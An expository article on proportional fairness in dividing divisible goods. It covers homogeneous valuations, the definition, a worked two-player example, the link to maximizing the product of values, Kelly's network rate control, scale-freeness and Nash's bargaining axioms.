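# Proportional fairness as a benchmark for dividing divisible goods

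## Divisible goods and homogeneous valuations

Proportional fairness is a rule for sharing out goods, such as fuel or computer time, that people can split into portions of any size. A division satisfies the rule when no other division would bring percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Frank Kelly introduced it in 1997 to share bandwidth on congested networks, and Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, describe it as the de facto solution to that problem. For a wide class of preferences, it gives the same division as two older ideas from economics, John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem and a market in which every buyer has the same budget. A large drawback is that people can sometimes do better under it by lying about what they want, so researchers also use it as a benchmark for mechanisms that give nobody a reason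 to lie.

### The model

There are n players and m goods. There is one unit of each good, and any fraction of it can go to any player. An allocation x is a list of these fractions, where xᵢⱼ is the part of good j that player i receives. No fraction is negative, and for each good the fractions add up to at most 1. They can add up to less than 1 because some mechanisms deliberately discard part of a good to encourage players to report their valuations truthfully. Player i's bundle, xᵢ, is everything she receives.

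Player i also has a valuation vᵢ, a function that attaches a number, zero or more, to every bundle. Cole and colleagues assume that a player's value depends only on her own bundle, so there is no spite or generosity in the numbers. They also assume that nobody pays. Their example is a set of teams inside an internet company that compete for the same resources, a setting where real payments would make little sense. (They let players have different weights, for instance to express priority. Here all players have the same weight.)

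The usual requirements on a valuation appear in Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*. The empty bundle has value zero and at least one bundle has positive value. The function is continuous, and it never falls when the bundle grows. Finally, it is concave: for any two bundles x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

v(t·x + (1−t)·y) ≥ t·v(x) + (1−t)·v(y).

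A valuation is concave if a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the same mixture of their values. For example, a player who values a fraction x of a single good at √x has a concave valuation. Half of the good is worth about 0.71 to her and all of it is worth 1, so half the good gives her more than half the value. The valuation x² is not concave, since half of the good is worth only 0.25. *Beyond Cake Cutting* (2022) points out that a player with this valuation would rather toss a coin for the whole good than take half for certain. The valuation x is the borderline case, since half the good gives exactly half the value.

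Each allocation gives a list of the players' values, and the utility set is the set of all such lists. With two players it is a region in the plane, with one player's value on each axis. If two players share one good and both have the valuation √x, the region is a quarter of a disc. If both have the valuation x, it is a triangle. If both have x², the outer edge curves inward towards the origin. When all valuations are concave, every point on the straight line between two possible lists is also possible. This is because mixing the two underlying allocations in the proportions t and 1−t gives every player at least the same mixture of her two values, and the divider can discard part of the share of anyone who gets more.

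### Homogeneity

A valuation is homogeneous of degree one if, for every bundle x and every factor f > 0,

v(f·x) = f·v(x).

A valuation is homogeneous of degree one if scaling a bundle scales its value by the same factor, so half the bundle is worth half as much. More generally, a valuation is homogeneous of degree d if v(f·x) = f^d·v(x). The valuation √x has degree ½, because a quarter of the good brings half the value. With two goods, the product of the two fractions has degree 2, because doubling both fractions makes the product four times as large. Taking the d-th root of a valuation of degree d gives a valuation of degree one that ranks all bundles in the same order, so the degree reflects the numerical scale more than the player's tastes. Cole and colleagues start from degree one and then extend most of their results to other degrees. Below, "homogeneous" on its own means degree one.

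In fair division, the word "homogeneous" is also applied to goods. A good is homogeneous if a player cares only about how much of it she gets, not which part. A tank of fuel is homogeneous in this sense, while a cake with cherries on one side is not. All the goods here are homogeneous, but this does not determine whether the valuations are.

With a single good, homogeneity makes the valuation linear, so a fraction x of the good is worth x times the value of the whole. With several goods there is much more freedom, but only in how value depends on the proportions of the goods. A homogeneous valuation can therefore express a player's preference for balanced bundles, but not diminishing returns as a bundle grows in fixed proportions.

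Adding concavity has a further consequence. For any bundles x and y,

v(x + y) = 2·v(½x + ½y) ≥ v(x) + v(y),

where the equality uses homogeneity and the inequality uses concavity. Two bundles together are therefore worth at least as much as the same two bundles apart. This rules out a player who can only ever use one of two goods, whichever she has more of. Her valuation is homogeneous, but each good alone is worth 1 to her and both together are still worth 1.

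### Four families of valuations

Four types of homogeneous valuation turn up again and again in this literature.

Linear valuations have the form v(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, where wⱼ is the value of the whole of good j. They describe perfect substitutes, which are goods that can replace each other at a fixed rate. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, give the example of Pepsi and Coca-Cola.

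At the opposite extreme are Leontief valuations, which treat the goods as perfect complements. The player wants the goods in a fixed ratio r₁ : r₂ : … : rₘ, and v(x) = minⱼ (xⱼ/rⱼ). The standard example is left and right shoes, but a more useful one is a computing job that needs processor time and memory. Suppose the job needs them in the ratio 1 : 2 and receives 0.3 of the processor time and 0.4 of the memory. Its value is min(0.3/1, 0.4/2) = 0.2, and a third of its processor time goes unused.

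Cobb-Douglas valuations multiply the contributions of the goods instead of adding them, as linear valuations do. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) writes them as the product of the terms xⱼ^wⱼ, all raised to the power 1/Σⱼwⱼ. The outer power makes the valuation homogeneous of degree one. With weights 3 and 1, for example, the product alone would have degree 4. The player can trade one good off against another, but her value is zero if she has none of a good with positive weight.

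The last family is CES, short for constant elasticity of substitution: v(x) = (Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ is at most 1 and not 0. The lower ρ is, the less easily one good replaces another. Setting ρ = 1 gives the linear formula, and the Leontief case is the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity. The limit as ρ goes to 0 is Cobb-Douglas, provided that the weights sum to 1.

The table compares them for a player who receives a fraction a of good A and a fraction b of good B. The two goods have equal weight, and receiving all of both is worth 1 in every row.

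| Valuation | Formula | a = 0.64, b = 0.16 | a = 0.32, b = 0.08 | a = 0.40, b = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ½a + ½b | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| CES, ρ = ½ | (½√a + ½√b)² | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Cobb-Douglas | √(a·b) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 1/(½/a + ½/b) | 0.256 | 0.128 | 0.40 |
| Leontief | min(a, b) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The second bundle is half of the first, and its value is half as large in every row, as homogeneity requires. The third bundle has the same total amount as the first, 0.80, but split equally. Replacing the first bundle with the third doesn't change the linear player's value, but the Leontief player's value goes up two and a half times.

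These families share a common structure. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, note that every concave, continuous and homogeneous valuation is the minimum of a possibly infinite collection of linear ones. For the Leontief valuation min(a, b), the collection is just a and b. For √(a·b), it consists of all the functions ½(t·a + b/t) with t > 0. At the first bundle in the table, the smallest of these is the one with t = ½, which equals 0.32. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also argue that the class is broad enough for practice, since most empirical work in economics uses utilities of this type.

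Homogeneity still excludes satiation, meaning a highest value that no bundle can exceed. A team that can use at most half of a cluster has the valuation min(x, 0.5), and doubling its share from a half to the whole adds nothing. (A Leontief player can have too many left shoes, but more shoes of both kinds always help her.) Garg and colleagues treat a common case of satiation, in which valuations are linear but the contribution of each good is capped. Homogeneity also excludes a fixed minimum need. If a program needs 0.3 of the memory before it runs at all, its valuation might be max(0, x − 0.3), and doubling its share from 0.4 to 0.8 raises its value from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of five instead of two. *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* (2026) studies a more extreme case, goods whose value jumps at a single breakpoint and is flat on either side. Several of the good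 properties of proportional fairness weaken or disappear when valuations are not homogeneous.

### Values without a common unit

Suppose Ann assigns 18 to good A and 2 to good B, and Ben assigns 6 to A and 4 to B. Is A worth three times as much to Ann as to Ben?

The question would have a clear meaning if Ann and Ben could also hold money and each valued it one for one. Ann would give up 18 dollars for A, and Ben would give up 6. Caradonna and Raines (2026) generalise this idea in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They treat several people's utilities as sharing a unit when some common transfer, such as t extra dollars for everyone, raises each person's utility by t. Without money, the 18 and the 6 no longer measure anything that Ann and Ben have in common. The paper opens with a 1957 remark by Luce and Raiffa, who could find no "outside thing" that both people might measure.

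Ann would make all the same choices if she wrote 180 and 20 instead of 18 and 2. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) therefore treats a linear valuation and any positive multiple of it as the same information. The same group's 2017 paper shows that if two concave, continuous, homogeneous valuations rank all bundles alike, one is a positive multiple of the other. Ratios within one player's valuation are therefore meaningful, although comparisons between Ann's numbers and Ben's are not. If Ann values one bundle at twice another, she is indifferent between the first bundle and double the second.

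One possible shared unit remains, based on a transfer Caradonna and Raines consider that multiplies a whole bundle by e^t, where e is the base of natural logarithms. If valuations are homogeneous, this adds t to the logarithm of every player's value. Percentage changes in value therefore have a common measure, even though the values themselves don't. This doesn't settle whether a 10% gain for Ann *ought* to count the same as a 10% gain for Ben, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim that a shared unit captures how well off people feel.

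The more common approach is to scale the numbers by dividing each player's valuation by her value for all the goods together, so that her total becomes 1. Ann's 18 and 2 become 0.9 and 0.1, and Ben's 6 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.4. The 0.9 means that A makes up nine tenths of the goods' total value to Ann. After scaling, A is worth one and a half times as much to Ann as to Ben, whereas the ratio of the raw numbers was three, so we can conclude little from either ratio alone. The fair-division website Spliddit gets the same effect by having each visitor spread 1,000 points over the goods.

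*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons people give for this "unit-sum" scaling. The scaling resembles giving each person one vote, and it stops anyone from getting more goods by inflating all her values at once. Aziz also records the old objection to comparing different people's utilities, which is strongest where there is no money. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) instead divides each person's values by their average, so that an object can be worth 40% more than average to one person and 20% more to another, and it notes that transferable money would make this step unnecessary. All such scalings set a common unit by stipulation, and the choice among them is partly a moral one.

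### Ann and Ben

With the totals scaled to 1, the example looks like this.

| | Good A | Good B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both valuations are linear. Linear valuations leave out complements, but they are what fair-division websites ask for in practice. Bogomolnaia and colleagues (2016) observe that determining how objects complement each other is hard with six objects and impossible with ten.

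If Ann receives a fraction a of good A and a fraction b of good B, and Ben receives the rest, their values are

Ann: 0.9a + 0.1b
Ben: 0.6(1 − a) + 0.4(1 − b).

The simplest allocation is the equal split, a = b = ½. Ann values her share at 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and Ben values his at 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. More generally, under any homogeneous valuation, a 1/n share of every good is worth exactly 1/n of the whole.

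In a plot of the utility set, the horizontal axis is Ann's value and the vertical axis is Ben's. If Ben takes everything, the point is (0, 1). As Ann receives more of good A, the point moves down and to the right along a straight edge to (0.9, 0.4), where Ann has all of A and Ben has all of B. On this edge Ann gains 0.03 for every 0.02 that Ben loses. As Ann then receives B as well, the point moves along a steeper edge to (1, 0), where she gains only 0.01 for every 0.04 that Ben loses.

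Handing over the goods in the opposite order leads through (0.1, 0.6), where each player holds the good that matters relatively more to the other. If both goods are given out completely, the players' utilities lie in the parallelogram with corners (0, 1), (0.9, 0.4), (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.6). Discarding goods adds the points below it, down to (0, 0), so the full utility set is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.9, 0.4) and (0, 1). The equal split, at (0.5, 0.5), is the centre of the parallelogram, some way short of the outer edge.

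## The definition of proportional fairness

If Ann takes two thirds of good A, and Ben takes the rest of A and all of B, each gets 0.6 instead of the 0.5 they get from the equal split. This point lies on the outer edge of the utility set, where Ann can gain only if Ben loses. To pick a point on the edge, we have to decide how large a gain for one player makes up for a given loss to the other. Proportional fairness compares gains and losses as percentages.

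An allocation x* is proportionally fair (PF) if, for every feasible allocation x′,

Σᵢ [vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x*)] / vᵢ(x*) ≤ 0.

Each term is one player's proportional change in value when x′ replaces x*. If her value goes from 0.5 to 0.6, her term is 0.2, a gain of 20%.

The formula divides by vᵢ(x*), so a PF allocation must give every player a positive value. Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024), in *Harm Ratio*, adopt the convention that a ratio with a zero denominator is infinite, so an allocation that gives some player zero value is not PF.

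There is an equivalent form that is often easier to work with. Each term in the sum equals vᵢ(x′)/vᵢ(x*) − 1, and there are n terms, so the condition becomes

Σᵢ vᵢ(x′)/vᵢ(x*) ≤ n.

Equivalently, the average ratio of new value to old value is at most 1. This form helps in proofs because the ratios, unlike the changes, are never negative.

### The PF allocation for Ann and Ben

On the edge from (0, 1) to (0.9, 0.4), Ann gains 0.03 for every 0.02 that Ben loses. At (0.6, 0.6), that trade is a 5% gain for Ann and a 3.3% loss for Ben, so the proportionally fair division gives Ann more. At (0.9, 0.4), it is a 3.3% gain for Ann and a 5% loss for Ben, so the fair division gives Ann less. The percentages are equal where Ann's value is 1.5 times Ben's. The only such point on the edge is (0.75, 0.5), where the trade is a 4% gain for Ann and a 4% loss for Ben.

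In the proportionally fair allocation, Ann gets 5/6 of good A, and Ben gets the remaining 1/6 of A and all of B. Ann's value is 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, and Ben's is 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 = 0.5. The table compares this allocation with three alternatives.

| Alternative (Ann, Ben) | Ann's change | Ben's change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | +20% | −20% | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | −20% | +20% | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −33.3% | 0% | −33.3% |

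Three alternatives aren't all of them, but the ratio form covers the rest. If an alternative gives Ann the value p and Ben the value q, the condition is

p/0.75 + q/0.5 ≤ 2.

The left side is linear in p and q, so its maximum over the quadrilateral is at a corner. At the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.9, 0.4) and (0, 1), it equals 0, 1.33, 2 and 2. No alternative gives a value above 2, so the allocation is proportionally fair.

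The points where the left side equals 2 form a straight line, and the upper edge of the utility set lies along it. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) uses the same geometry for n players. If the PF values are known, the whole utility set must lie on or below the flat surface where the ratios add up to n. With two players, this surface is a line that meets each axis at twice that player's PF value, so the PF point is the midpoint of the segment between the axes. Here the line runs from 1.5 on Ann's axis to 1 on Ben's, and its midpoint is (0.75, 0.5).

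The two allocations with zeros in the table do not tie with (0.75, 0.5), because each fails the condition when it is tested itself. The condition measures percentages from the allocation under test, so a switch and its reversal have different starting points. In the move from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.75, 0.5), Ann loses 16.7% and Ben gains 25%, for a total of +8.3%, so (0.9, 0.4) fails. The allocation (0.6, 0.6) fails by the same margin, with the roles exchanged. The equal split fails by much more, because Ann gains 50% in the move to (0.75, 0.5) and Ben loses nothing.

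### The greatest product of values

The PF allocation also maximizes the product of values, as does the solution in Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. In the example, the product is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 at the PF allocation, 0.36 at both (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6), and 0.25 at the equal split.

**From the condition to the product.** Suppose that x* is proportionally fair, let x′ be any other feasible allocation, and write rᵢ for the ratio vᵢ(x′)/vᵢ(x*). The proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: for n numbers that are zero or more, the n-th root of their product is never greater than their average. (For 2 and 8, the root of the product is 4 and the average is 5.) Therefore

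(r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n) ≤ (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n ≤ 1,

where the last step is the PF condition in its ratio form. So the product of the ratios is at most 1. But the product of the ratios is just the product of the values at x′ divided by the product of the values at x*, so no x′ can have a greater product than x*.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the utility set. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015), in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, prove the result without assuming anything about the players' valuations or the set of possible allocations.

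The converse, that the greatest product implies the PF condition, depends on the shape of the utility set. Suppose the set is convex, meaning that every mixture of two possible lists of values is also possible. This holds when all valuations are concave. Let x* have the greatest product, and suppose it fails the PF condition. Then for some x′ the sum of the proportional changes from x* to x′ is a positive number S.

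Now move only a small fraction t of the way from the values at x* to the values at x′. Player i then has the value vᵢ(x*) + t·[vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x*)], and convexity guarantees that some allocation gives everyone these values. Instead of the product, look at its logarithm, which is a sum:

L(t) = Σᵢ log(vᵢ(x*) + t·[vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x*)]).

The slope of log v is 1/v. At t = 0, the slope of L is therefore

Σᵢ [vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x*)] / vᵢ(x*) = S,

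which is exactly the sum in the PF condition. Since S is positive, L increases at first as t moves away from 0, so a short step towards x′ gives a greater product than x* has. This contradicts the choice of x*, and so x* must meet the condition after all.

For example, the product at (0.9, 0.4) is 0.36. Moving a tenth of the way towards (0.75, 0.5), to (0.885, 0.41), raises the product to about 0.363.

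Ebadian and colleagues give this proof for a much wider class of collective decisions and credit Kelly with the original version for communication networks. Their assumption is a little weaker than convexity, requiring only that for any mixture of two lists of values, some allocation gives every player at least her value in the mixture. This assumption holds for Ann and Ben even if the divider has to hand out all the goods.

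The equivalence implies that a PF allocation always exists when valuations are concave and homogeneous. Because valuations are continuous and supplies are limited, some allocation maximizes the product of the players' values. That maximum is positive, since an equal split gives every player a positive value. Nicosia and colleagues show that a PF allocation may not exist when the utility set is not convex.

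It also gives a practical way to find the allocation. Checking the definition directly would mean comparing x* with infinitely many alternatives, whereas maximising the sum of logarithms is a single optimisation problem. When the valuations are concave, this sum is concave too, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

### Unique values, but not always a unique allocation

Two PF allocations always give each player the same value. Nicosia and colleagues have a short proof. Suppose that x* and y* are both proportionally fair, and write sᵢ for vᵢ(x*)/vᵢ(y*). Since y* is proportionally fair and x* is one of its alternatives, the sᵢ add up to at most n. With the roles reversed, the numbers 1/sᵢ also add up to at most n. Hence

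Σᵢ (sᵢ + 1/sᵢ) ≤ 2n.

But for any positive number s,

s + 1/s − 2 = (s − 1)²/s ≥ 0,

so each of the n terms is at least 2, and it equals 2 only if sᵢ = 1. The sum can stay within 2n only if every sᵢ is 1, which means that every player has the same value in both allocations.

Different allocations can give the same PF values. If Ann and Ben both valued each good at 0.5, their PF values would be 0.5 each, and many allocations would achieve them. For example, Ann could take A and Ben B, Ann could take B and Ben A, or they could split both goods equally. The allocation can also vary with Leontief players. If a computing job can't use all of its processor time, the surplus can stay with it or go to another job that can't use it either, without changing anyone's value.

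With the actual valuations in the example, only one allocation is proportionally fair. At every point on the upper edge below Ben's corner, Ben must keep all of good B, so Ann needs exactly 5/6 of good A to reach her value of 0.75.

Each player gets the same value in every PF allocation, so we can speak of a player's PF value without specifying the allocation. Ann's PF value is 0.75 and Ben's is 0.5.

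### Weights

Sometimes the players should not count equally. Cole and colleagues give each player a positive weight bᵢ and change the condition to

Σᵢ bᵢ·[vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x*)] / vᵢ(x*) ≤ 0.

A 10% gain for a player with weight 2 now offsets a 20% loss for a player with weight 1. In ratio form, the weighted sum Σᵢ bᵢ·vᵢ(x′)/vᵢ(x*) is at most Σᵢ bᵢ. Both halves of the proof still hold with weighted averages in place of ordinary ones. The allocation maximises the product of vᵢ(x)^bᵢ over all players or, equivalently, the sum Σᵢ bᵢ·log vᵢ(x). Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the allocation.

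Cole and colleagues note that a weight can stand for a job's priority in a computing cluster, a party's clout in a negotiation, or a buyer's budget in a market. They assume that whoever runs the mechanism sets the weights, since players would not report them truthfully.

A weight can also stand for a number of people. Suppose a player with weight 3 is a team of three people who have the same concave, homogeneous valuation v and share their bundle x equally. Each member gets v(x/3) = v(x)/3, so together they contribute (v(x)/3)³ to the product. The constant factor 1/27 does not affect which allocation maximizes the product, so the team does exactly as well as one player with valuation v and weight 3.

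Giving Ann twice Ben's weight moves the allocation to (0.9, 0.4), where she gets all of A and he gets all of B. The weighted ratio sum, 2p/0.9 + q/0.4, is 3 at that corner and lower at the other three, which confirms the condition. The allocation stays at the corner for any weight between 1.5 and 9 times Ben's. Ann starts to receive some of good B only above 9 times, because on the next stretch of the edge she gains only 0.01 for every 0.04 that Ben loses.

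### Kelly's network problem

Kelly, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, arrived at the criterion while working out how a communication network should divide its capacity among users when it can't observe how much each of them values a faster connection. Massoulié (2007), in *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness*, describes Kelly's solution. Users choose their weights, and the network divides capacity by weighted proportional fairness. If users choose their weights well, given their private valuations and the network's response, the allocation maximises the sum of their utilities.

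Kelly's set-up differs from the one here in two ways. His users pay for what they get, and each user's weight is their payment, so their utilities have money as a common unit. The network's PF condition also compares users' data rates rather than the benefit they get from those rates.

Massoulié gives a small example of a network with two links, each with capacity 1. One user sends data over the first link only, another over the second link only, and a third over both. In the terms of the model, the links are the goods, and the third user has a Leontief valuation, because she needs equal capacity on both. With equal weights, the PF rates are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. To check this, write the three rates in any alternative as p, q and s. The sum of the ratios is

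p/(2/3) + q/(2/3) + s/(1/3) = 1.5(p + s) + 1.5(q + s) ≤ 3,

since neither p + s nor q + s can exceed a link's capacity.

The third user gets half the rate of each of the others because her data uses capacity on both links. Raising her rate to 1/2, equal to theirs, would increase it by 50% and reduce each of theirs by 25%. Cutting her off would increase each of their rates by 50% and reduce hers by 100%. In both cases, the percentage changes sum to zero.

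A large network has no central computer that could solve this optimisation problem for all its users. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) proved that rates can settle at a proportionally fair optimum without one. They studied algorithms that generalise the rule of raising a rate in steady steps and cutting it by a proportion when the network signals congestion. TCP, the internet's main transmission protocol, controls congestion in a similar way. The proof shows that the network's overall objective is a Lyapunov function, which keeps moving in one direction as the rates adjust, until they reach the optimum.

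Mobile networks still widely use a proportional fair scheduler. *Energy Efficient Downlink mMIMO Using Dynamic Antenna and Power Adaptation* (2026) describes it as ranking users by their current data rate relative to their own running average.

### Two ideas with similar names

Proportionality is a much older and weaker requirement. It is met when each player gets at least 1/n of her value for all the goods, which for Ann and Ben means at least 0.5 each. The equal split and (0.6, 0.6) both meet this requirement, but neither is proportionally fair. Cole and colleagues point out that every PF allocation satisfies proportionality, but the converse does not hold.

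Dividing a good in proportion to bids is the other source of confusion. If one person bids 3 and another bids 1, they get three quarters and one quarter of the good. With a single good and homogeneous valuations, this is the same as weighted proportional fairness with the bids as weights. Each person's value is then proportional to her share xᵢ, and Σᵢ bᵢ·log xᵢ is largest when each share is the person's bid bᵢ divided by the sum of the bids.

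With several goods, the result depends on how people bid. Suppose Ann and Ben bid their values for each good. For good A the bids are 0.9 and 0.6, so Ann gets 60% of it. For good B they are 0.1 and 0.4, so she gets 20%. Her value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and Ben's is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. Both do better than under the equal split, but both would prefer the allocation that gives them 0.6 each. Dividing each good separately leaves Ann with a fifth of good B, which matters far more to Ben, and Ben with two fifths of good A. The PF condition applies to whole allocations, so it accounts for trades between the goods. Moving from the proportional division to the PF allocation would raise Ann's value by 34% and lower Ben's by 11%.

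## Scale-freeness and Pareto optimality

Proportional fairness is scale-free, meaning that multiplying one player's valuation by a positive constant doesn't change which allocations are proportionally fair. Ann and Ben's valuations each totaled 1, but rescaling them would have led to the same division. Proportional fairness is also Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Many other rules have both properties, so singling out the rule that maximizes the product of values takes two further axioms from Nash's 1950 theory.

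### Changing the units

If player i's valuation changes from vᵢ to c·vᵢ, her term in the sum of logarithms becomes

log(c·vᵢ(x)) = log c + log vᵢ(x).

The extra log c is the same for every allocation, so the maximizing allocation doesn't change. The definition gives the same conclusion without logarithms, because c cancels out of the ratio vᵢ(x′)/vᵢ(x*).

Suppose Ben multiplies his values by ten, to 6 for good A and 4 for good B.

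| Allocation (Ann's value, Ben's old value) | Product before | Product after | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.36 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| (0.75, 0.5) | 0.375 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5.75 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.36 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

Multiplying Ben's values by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the PF allocation still has the greatest product. The allocation with the greatest sum changes from the one that gives Ann 0.9 and Ben 0.4 to the one that gives Ben everything. A rule that makes the players' values equal shifts goods toward Ann instead. It used to give each player a value of 0.6, but now it gives Ann all of good A and about 76% of good B, because Ben's larger numbers make him appear better off.

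Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, explains that this pattern is general. Players gain by inflating their scale if the rule maximises the sum and by deflating it if the rule equalises values, while neither trick has any effect on the product. (Ben can still gain by lying about how much good A is worth to him relative to good B.)

### Powers and constants

Scale-freeness covers units and nothing else. If we replace Ben's valuation with its square root, he still ranks all bundles in the same order, but the objective becomes

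log v_Ann(x) + ½·log v_Ben(x).

Changing Ben's valuation to its square root has the same effect as halving his weight. As the earlier calculation with weights showed, this moves the allocation from (0.75, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.4), measured in the old values, so Ben loses a fifth of his value. If Ann's valuation also changes to its square root, the whole objective halves and the allocation returns to where it started.

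*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives an example of the same effect in bargaining. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The EU's payoff is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get zero if the talks fail. The product of their payoffs is greatest at a tariff of ½. Doubling the EU's payoff leaves the tariff at ½, but changing the country's payoff to √t lowers it to ⅓. In bargaining theory, the square root means that the country dislikes risk, which here benefits the EU.

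This isn't much of a problem for the valuations studied here, because once we require them to be homogeneous of degree one, the only arbitrary choice is the unit.

Adding a constant to a player's values can also change the allocation. If someone adds 1 to all of Ben's values, perhaps to count something he already owns, the allocation moves to (0.9, 0.4) again, this time because his gains and losses are smaller percentages of a larger total. At that point, returning a little of good A to Ben would lower Ann's value by 3.3% for every 1.4% it raised his. The constant has no effect if the zero point moves with it, so that we measure each value from what the player has with an empty bundle.

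### Pareto optimality

Suppose that x* is proportionally fair and that some other allocation x′ makes one player better off and nobody worse off. Then every term in the sum

Σᵢ [vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x*)] / vᵢ(x*)

is at least zero and one term is positive. The sum is therefore positive, which contradicts the PF condition. So no such x′ exists, and x* is Pareto optimal. The argument needs no assumptions about the valuations. It does allow a PF allocation to leave some of a good unused, as with the surplus processor time of a Leontief job, but only if nobody could benefit from it.

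The equal split is not Pareto optimal, since both players do better at (0.6, 0.6). An allocation of these two goods is Pareto optimal only if nothing is wasted and Ann has none of good B unless she has all of good A. If she has some of B while Ben has some of A, both can gain from a swap.

That still leaves infinitely many allocations, namely every point on the two upper edges of the utility set, from (0, 1) through (0.9, 0.4) to (1, 0). These include both endpoints, which each leave one player with nothing. As Moulin remarks, Pareto optimality has no bearing on distribution. With a single good that everybody wants more of, every division without leftovers is Pareto optimal.

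Requiring scale-freeness as well as Pareto optimality still leaves several rules. Dictatorship gives Ann everything, whatever the units. Another rule scales everyone's total to 1 and then maximises the sum, which leads to (0.9, 0.4). *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2018) mentions this method as one way to make total welfare scale-free. A third rule, equal relative gains, gives both players the same fraction of their best possible value and makes that fraction as large as possible, which leads to (0.6, 0.6) for Ann and Ben.

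### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asks what two people should each expect to get when they can cooperate in several ways. He plots the utility pairs they can reach, with (0, 0) representing no cooperation. The set of these pairs is convex because the two can agree to toss a coin between any two outcomes. A solution is a rule that picks one point from each such set. Nash requires the rule to satisfy the following conditions.

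1. Pareto optimality: the rule never picks a point if another point in the set is better for both people. (This is slightly weaker than the usual version, since it tolerates a missed gain for only one of them.)
2. Symmetry: if swapping the two people's utilities leaves the set unchanged, they get equal utilities. Nash interprets this as equal bargaining skill.
3. Invariance to scale and origin: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the underlying agreement. Nash doesn't number this as an axiom. His theory of utility leaves the unit and the zero open, and he then puts the zero at no cooperation.
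4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the set shrinks but still contains the point that the rule picked, the rule picks it again.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions, the one that picks the greatest product of utilities.

Nash's own example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5, for a product of 60. This doesn't mean that Bill gained more than Jack, since Nash treats both utility scales as arbitrary.

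Bill and Jack each have possessions to fall back on, while Ann and Ben start with nothing. Proportional fairness is therefore Nash's rule with a starting point of zero for each person, and a different starting point would give a different answer. If Ann and Ben were each entitled to half of everything unless they agreed otherwise, Nash's rule would maximise the product of their gains above 0.5. Ann would then get about 0.625 and Ben about 0.583, which is more than his PF value of 0.5.

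### Why only the product survives

Nash's proof is short and relies mainly on the PF condition. It starts by dividing Ann's values by 0.75 and Ben's by 0.5, so that the PF point becomes (1, 1). In these units, the ratio form of the PF condition means that the players' values add up to at most 2 in every allocation. The utility set therefore fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

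The triangle is symmetric, so the rule must give both players the same value, and Pareto optimality then requires (1, 1). The actual utility set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by independence the rule must pick (1, 1) from it too. In the original units, this is (0.75, 0.5). The same argument works for n players if the triangle is replaced by the set of values that add up to at most n.

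We still need to check that the product itself meets the axioms. We have already seen that it is Pareto optimal and scale-free, and measuring values from the point of no cooperation makes the choice of origin irrelevant. Symmetry follows because (p, q) and (q, p) have the same product and a convex set has only one point with the greatest product. Independence holds because the point with the greatest product in a set also has the greatest product in any subset that contains it.

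The triangle is also the set of utilities two players can get by sharing a single good that each values at 2. In effect, the theorem extends the equal split of one good to every other problem by changing units and removing options.

The rules in this table show that every axiom is necessary. They all use (0, 0) as the zero point and break ties by choosing the most equal of the tied outcomes.

| Rule | Ann, Ben | Axiom it breaks |
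|---|---|---|
| Greatest product | (0.75, 0.5) | None |
| Nobody gets anything | (0, 0) | Pareto optimality |
| Ann takes everything | (1, 0) | Symmetry |
| Greatest sum, without scaling | (0.9, 0.4) | Invariance to scale |
| Equal values | (0.6, 0.6) | Invariance to scale |
| Greatest sum, best values scaled to 1 | (0.9, 0.4) | Independence |
| Equal relative gains | (0.6, 0.6) | Independence |

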